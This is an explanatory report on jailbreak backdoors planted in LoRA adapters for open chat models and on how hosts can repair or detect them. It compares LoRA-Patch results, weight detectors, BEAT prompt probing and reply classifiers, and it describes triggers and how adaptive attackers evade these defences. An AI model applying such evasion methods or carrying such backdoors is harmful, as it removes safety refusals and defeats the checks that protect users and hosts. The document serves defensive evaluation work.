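Most of the correction pushes towards the base model's representation of refusal. A smaller term adjusts for how the adapter has changed that representation. Building the patch for Llama-3-8B took about 15 seconds.

Huo and colleagues trained maths adapters for three chat models and gave them jailbreak backdoors using the five trigger designs from BackdoorLLM. They compared the patch with further training on clean data, pruning and CROW. The table gives average jailbreak success when the trigger is present.

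| Model | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW | LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.77% | 78.38% | 80.20% | 74.55% | 38.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.74% | 72.73% | 74.95% | 71.72% | 40.20% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.18% | 78.59% | 75.76% | 78.59% | 50.11% |

The three alternatives did almost nothing, as in BackdoorLLM. LoRA-Patch roughly halved the attack success rate on the Llama models. Average accuracy on maths questions fell by only 1.4 to 2.3 points across the three models. Results varied between triggers. On Llama-3-8B, 22.22% of attacks still succeeded with the invented word and 55.54% with the topic phrase.

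The patch was less effective on adapters for commonsense questions. The average fell from 73.54% to 42.02% on Llama-3-8B, from 75.36% to 60.37% on Llama-3.1-8B, and only from 78.59% to 71.12% on Mistral. Huo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method works on more than one task, but on Mistral the patch lost most of its benefit.

The main tests used maths questions as the harmless prompts, to match the adapters. With general instructions from Alpaca instead, average jailbreak success on Llama-3-8B fell from the 38.97% in the table to 22.8%, and maths accuracy was no worse. A host can therefore build the patch without examples of the adapter's task.

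Huo and colleagues do not report how often the models complied without the trigger, or how often the original models complied. If the original Mistral refused as rarely here as it did in BackdoorLLM, there was little refusal for the backdoor to remove, and the patch lowered compliance by making the model more likely to refuse in general.

The formula also suggests this, since it adds the same correction to every prompt. In the invented layer, adding 1.1 to the refusal score would raise a harmful request containing the phrase from 1 to 2.1, just enough for a refusal. A request for a soup recipe would rise from 0 to 1.1 and still get an answer. But a harmless question about poisonous mushrooms would rise from 1.5 to 2.6, and the model would refuse it. Maths and commonsense questions would not reveal this problem.

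The patch can fail badly when applied to other layers. Patching the middle layers of Llama-3-8B reduced both jailbreak success and maths accuracy to zero, as would happen if the model refused everything. Patching the early layers raised jailbreak success to 100%, while maths accuracy was again zero. The model probably produced nonsense, which the scorer counted as compliance because it contained no refusal.

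Huo and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the adapter with this defence in mind. On Llama-3-8B, the patch lowered average jailbreak success only from 79% to 62% for this attacker, but from 79% to 35% for one who ignored the defence. Zhang and colleagues report a jailbreak backdoor that survived all seven defences they tried, which did not include LoRA-Patch. Much longer retraining cut the backdoor's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 98.6% to 4.3%, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.2% to 38.1%.

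## What to test before loading an adapter, and what a pass means

Because repair is unreliable, a host is better off checking an adapter for a backdoor before loading it. But the check may not be worth the effort. Anyone who runs an open model can already remove its refusals within minutes, so a hidden way to remove them seems to add little.

### Who has something to lose

The objection holds for a private user who wants harmful answers, and nearly holds for one who doesn't. A jailbreak backdoor changes the reply only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a harmful request, which should rarely happen by accident. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is a request the model would refuse, 1 in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase, and the two are unrelated. Both then occur in 1 prompt in 10 million. Someone who types 50 prompts a day would set off the backdoor about once every 550 years on average.

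By contrast, a company that serves a stranger's adapter to the public at a million prompts a day can expect the same coincidence about every ten days. If the phrase is common enough to appear in 1 prompt in 100, it happens ten times a day.

The company also has to worry about people who know the trigger phrase. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a useful model, waits for a company to build a product on it, and then uses the trigger so that the company is blamed for the harmful replies. The attacker can stay anonymous, but the company has to answer for its product's output. Running an uncensored model at home wouldn't achieve this, because nobody would blame the company for the replies.

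The calculation also assumed that the phrase and the harmful request are unrelated, which isn't true for some triggers. In the experiments by Hao and colleagues, the trigger was the topic of robbery, which is much more common in harmful requests than in ordinary ones. In a roleplaying adapter, the trigger could be the character's name, which would appear in nearly every conversation. With triggers like these, a private user could realistically jailbreak the model by accident too.

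Liu and colleagues argue that malicious adapters are especially dangerous when people run models locally, because no provider can step in. They point to character.ai, a roleplaying service that added interventions for conversations about self-harm after the death of a 14-year-old user. Those interventions don't protect someone who runs a model at home.

Their example is a roleplaying adapter that produces suicide-inducing content in response to a user. That backdoor does harm without a harmful request, whereas a jailbreak backdoor works only if the user asks for something the model would refuse. A jailbreak backdoor is therefore less dangerous for most people when they run the model locally. The exception is someone in crisis who asks about ways to harm themselves, because the refusal would have protected them and nobody else will see the reply at home.

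The amount of testing should depend on who will type the prompts. A private user might reasonably stop after checking the file and the refusals, while a company should also do the later tests.

### The source and the exact file

The host should first record where the adapter came from and the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so if the hash of the file on the server differs from the recorded one, the host is not running the adapter it tested.

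Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page advises people to load models from users and organisations they trust and to rely on signed commits, which are uploads with a cryptographic signature. A valid signature ties the file to its signer but doesn't show how the adapter was trained. An honest uploader may have merged in a stranger's work without knowing what was in it.

The adapter's configuration file lists the matrices it changes, and an unusual combination is a reason to look more closely. Liu and colleagues counted 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 789 of them used one of four combinations. Merging a backdoor confined to the feed-forward layers into an adapter that changes only query and value matrices produces a combination outside those four. But Liu and colleagues also made backdoored adapters with the most common combination, so a normal configuration doesn't show that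 an adapter is safe.

The site that hosts the file may also show scan results. A July 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, unsafe pickle files and secrets such as passwords, along with third-party scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, announced in October 2025 that its results also appear on Hugging Face.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves model weights by default in pickle, a format for saving Python objects. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden in it. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation cites this risk as the reason for both its own pickle scanner and the third-party ones.

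Hugging Face's list of scans includes no test of how a model answers prompts. Hugging Face describes JFrog's scanner as detecting "malicious behavior in machine learning models". JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that the scanner looks for models that execute code while loading, then checks whether the code is malicious. Hugging Face describes Protect AI's scanner as catching exploits in pickle, Keras and other files, and the improvements in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* also concern code inside files.

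A failed scan is a good reason not to load the file, although JFrog warns that some models marked "Dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones have no such mark. A passed scan means the scanners found no dangerous code. Many adapters use safetensors, a format that stores numbers and no executable code, so a code scanner should find nothing in them even if those numbers contain a jailbreak backdoor.

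### Refusals compared with the base model

The next step is to send the same harmful requests to the base model with and without the adapter, using the same system prompt, number of tries and scorer. The number of requests needed follows from the earlier audit arithmetic. If the adapter clearly increases compliance, it has weakened the model's refusals, whether through a backdoor, open uncensoring or ordinary fine-tuning. A company doesn't need to know the cause, because a model that complies too often is unsuitable for the public.

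A pass shows only that the model refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested adapters whose trigger was a Shakespeare quotation of about 60 to 70 tokens. Without the quotation, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct complied with none of 50 harmful requests, so both adapters would have passed this step. With the quotation, they complied with 82% and 56% of the requests, respectively.

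### Contexts and candidate phrases

The host should then repeat the harmful requests in the settings where people will use the model, including the service's own system prompt, long conversations and every language it supports. A test with one short message can't activate a backdoor that needs two topics in different turns. The host should also vary the requests. Yi and colleagues built a backdoor that worked for only one class of harmful request, so a tester who tried only other classes would have missed it.

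Past customer prompts are a good source of text for testing. If a host adds a harmful request to each of 2,000 randomly chosen prompts and the model refuses every time, the host can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.15% of customer prompts contain something that removes refusals (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests). This is direct evidence about accidental jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about a phrase that only the attacker will ever type.

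For those, the host has to guess, using lists of candidate phrases or the trigger searches described earlier. If a phrase stops refusals when the adapter is loaded but not on the base model alone, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. If no phrase does, the host has ruled out those phrases as triggers, along with any other trigger whose backdoor they would have activated. How many other triggers that covers depends on how the backdoor responds to similar phrases, as the difference between Lelle's two triggers showed. A 60-token quotation is far too long to find by trying combinations.

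### The weights

A detector that examines an adapter's weights can look for traces of a backdoor without guessing the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026), the later version of their February study, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested such a detector on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three models, and it classified all of them correctly. But with only 50 clean adapters per model, the true false-alarm rate for any one model could still be as high as 7%.

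The detector's most informative statistic differed between models. On Llama it was kurtosis, which alone ranked a clean and a poisoned adapter in the correct order about 98% of the time, compared with 79% on Gemma. This helps explain why each base model needs its own calibration.

A flag means the weights are unusual for that base model. Most flagged adapters may still be clean, so the sensible response is to test further or find another adapter. A pass means only that the detector found no familiar trace in the attention matrices of the one layer it examines. An attacker may also have hidden the traces. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that PEFTGuard detected none of the adapters made with the method Chen published in 2025, despite near-perfect accuracy on its own collection.

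### The configuration that will run

Finally, the host should repeat the behaviour tests on the exact combination it will use, with every adapter merged and the weights stored at the precision used in service. The clearest reason is Ding's paired adapters, which removed refusals only when merged. If the combination fails, the host should not use those adapters together, even if each passed alone and nobody intended the effect. A pass applies only to that combination, so the host needs to test again after adding an adapter or changing the base model.

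The harmless partner can also be the problem. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeated the LoRATK attack on two small chat models by merging a backdoor adapter into one for commonsense questions. The refusal rates, measured by phrase counting on 99 harmful requests, were:

| Model | Before merging in the backdoor | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0–2% | 4–5% |
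| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98–99% | 9–10% |

The backdoor adapter clearly made the difference on Qwen, but on Llama there was almost no refusal left for it to remove. The survey attributes this to the Llama model's weak safety training, but the original model refused 82 of 100 harmful requests in another of the survey's experiments. The clean commonsense adapter is a more likely cause, and it may also have been the cause in the original LoRATK tests on Llama. A host can check the cause by testing the base model, each adapter alone and the combination, and by reading some of the replies.

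### Two ways to report a pass

Suppose a company reviews an adapter that summarises medical notes, and it passes every step. An accurate report might read:

> The reviewers tested the file with the recorded hash on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the precision the service uses and with no other adapter loaded. With the adapter, the model complied with 9 of 400 harmful requests, compared with 8 without it. None of 500 candidate phrases, each tried with ten kinds of harmful request, weakened its refusals. A detector calibrated for this model found nothing unusual in the attention matrices of one layer. The reviewers found no backdoor, but they did not examine the feed-forward matrices and would probably have missed a trigger unlike any of the 500 phrases.

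A report that overclaims might read:

> The adapter passed a full safety audit and contains no backdoor.

Both describe the same results. The second leaves out the file, the model and the tests, so nobody can tell later whether it still applies. None of the tests can support its main claim, either. Even in the refusal comparison, the difference between 9 and 8 replies has a standard error of about 4, so the adapter could have raised compliance by 2 percentage points without the reviewers noticing.

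A pass should reassure the company more if the review catches a larger share of poisoned adapters. Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is poisoned and the review wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones. If it catches 80% of poisoned adapters, about 1 in 4,700 of those that pass is poisoned, a clear improvement. If attackers have prepared for the tests and the review catches only 10%, the figure is about 1 in 1,060, so the company learns almost nothing from a pass.

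### Checking replies

A jailbreak backdoor does its damage through harmful replies, so a host can have a second model read each request and its reply, and block the reply if it is harmful. The host doesn't need to know the trigger, and the check also catches jailbreaks unrelated to the adapter.

Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers in Ding's tests, could do this job. It flagged over 90% of the merged models' replies to harmful requests, but also at least a quarter of the unmodified models' replies. Some harmful replies would probably get through, and the figures don't show how often the classifier would block ordinary conversations.

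The classifier should also see the whole conversation. Yi and colleagues tested a backdoor that spread a harmful answer over two replies, so that each reply looked less harmful on its own.

The second model must be independent of the adapter. If the adapted model judges its own replies, a trigger in the conversation may affect its judgement too. A safety classifier downloaded from a stranger may also contain a backdoor, as Lelle's backdoored injection filters show.

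### Checking prompts with BEAT

BEAT, the method in *Probe before You Talk*, checks each prompt for the trigger's effect before the model answers it. The host puts the user's prompt after a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and sends both to the model. The model still refuses the probe if the prompt is ordinary, but starts to answer it if the prompt contains the trigger. In effect, the host runs the earlier test, which used past customer prompts, on every new prompt.

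For each prompt, BEAT samples the first ten words of ten replies and compares them with ten stored replies to the probe alone. Another small model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then pairs the new replies with the stored ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible:

score = min over pairings of (1/10) Σ distance(stored replyᵢ, its partner)

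Suppose two refusals are 0.05 apart and a refusal and an answer are 0.8 apart. If all ten new replies are refusals, the score is 0.05. If eight are answers, the score is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.05)/10 = 0.65. The host sets a threshold between such values, for instance one that 95% of clean prompts score below.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, using three kinds of trigger on each. They also tested it on the five backdoored Llama 2 models from the trigger-finding competition. At a 5% false-alarm rate, BEAT caught every prompt that contained a trigger. When they set the threshold using only clean prompts, it caught 99–100% on Llama-3.1 and Mistral, with 5–8% false alarms. The check took about a second per prompt on Llama-3.1.

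With a false-alarm rate of 5%, BEAT would flag 50,000 harmless prompts a day on a service that handles a million. Blocking them all would annoy many customers, but the host can instead answer flagged prompts with the base model alone, so that the customer loses the adapter's skill for only one reply. BEAT also flags many ordinary jailbreak prompts, which may work without the adapter, so comparing replies with and without it helps the host interpret the alarm.

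An attacker who knew the exact probe could train the backdoored model to keep refusing it, and BEAT then did slightly worse than random guessing. Yi and colleagues therefore advise the host to keep the probe secret and change it. Ten-word samples are also too short when the model apologises before it complies. Against one such backdoor, BEAT ranked a triggered prompt above a clean one 47% of the time with ten-word samples and 96% of the time with fifty-word samples.

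BEAT did much worse in an independent test reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, catching only 0–2% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Three had no chat training, so they may not have refused the probe reliably. A fourth, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a backdoor that worked only 4–8% of the time in two related experiments, which left little to detect.

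The result for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is harder to dismiss. The model's backdoor worked 80–84% of the time in the same two experiments, yet BEAT caught 1 triggered prompt in 50. When Yi and colleagues ran BEAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it caught every prompt with a similar Shakespeare quotation. The difference could be due to the smaller model, the use of an adapter or how the two teams ran BEAT.

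A host can find out whether BEAT works on its own model by first trying it, in isolation, on a research adapter with a known trigger. It can test the phrase list and the weight detector the same way. If a check misses the known backdoor, passing it is no evidence that a stranger's adapter is clean.
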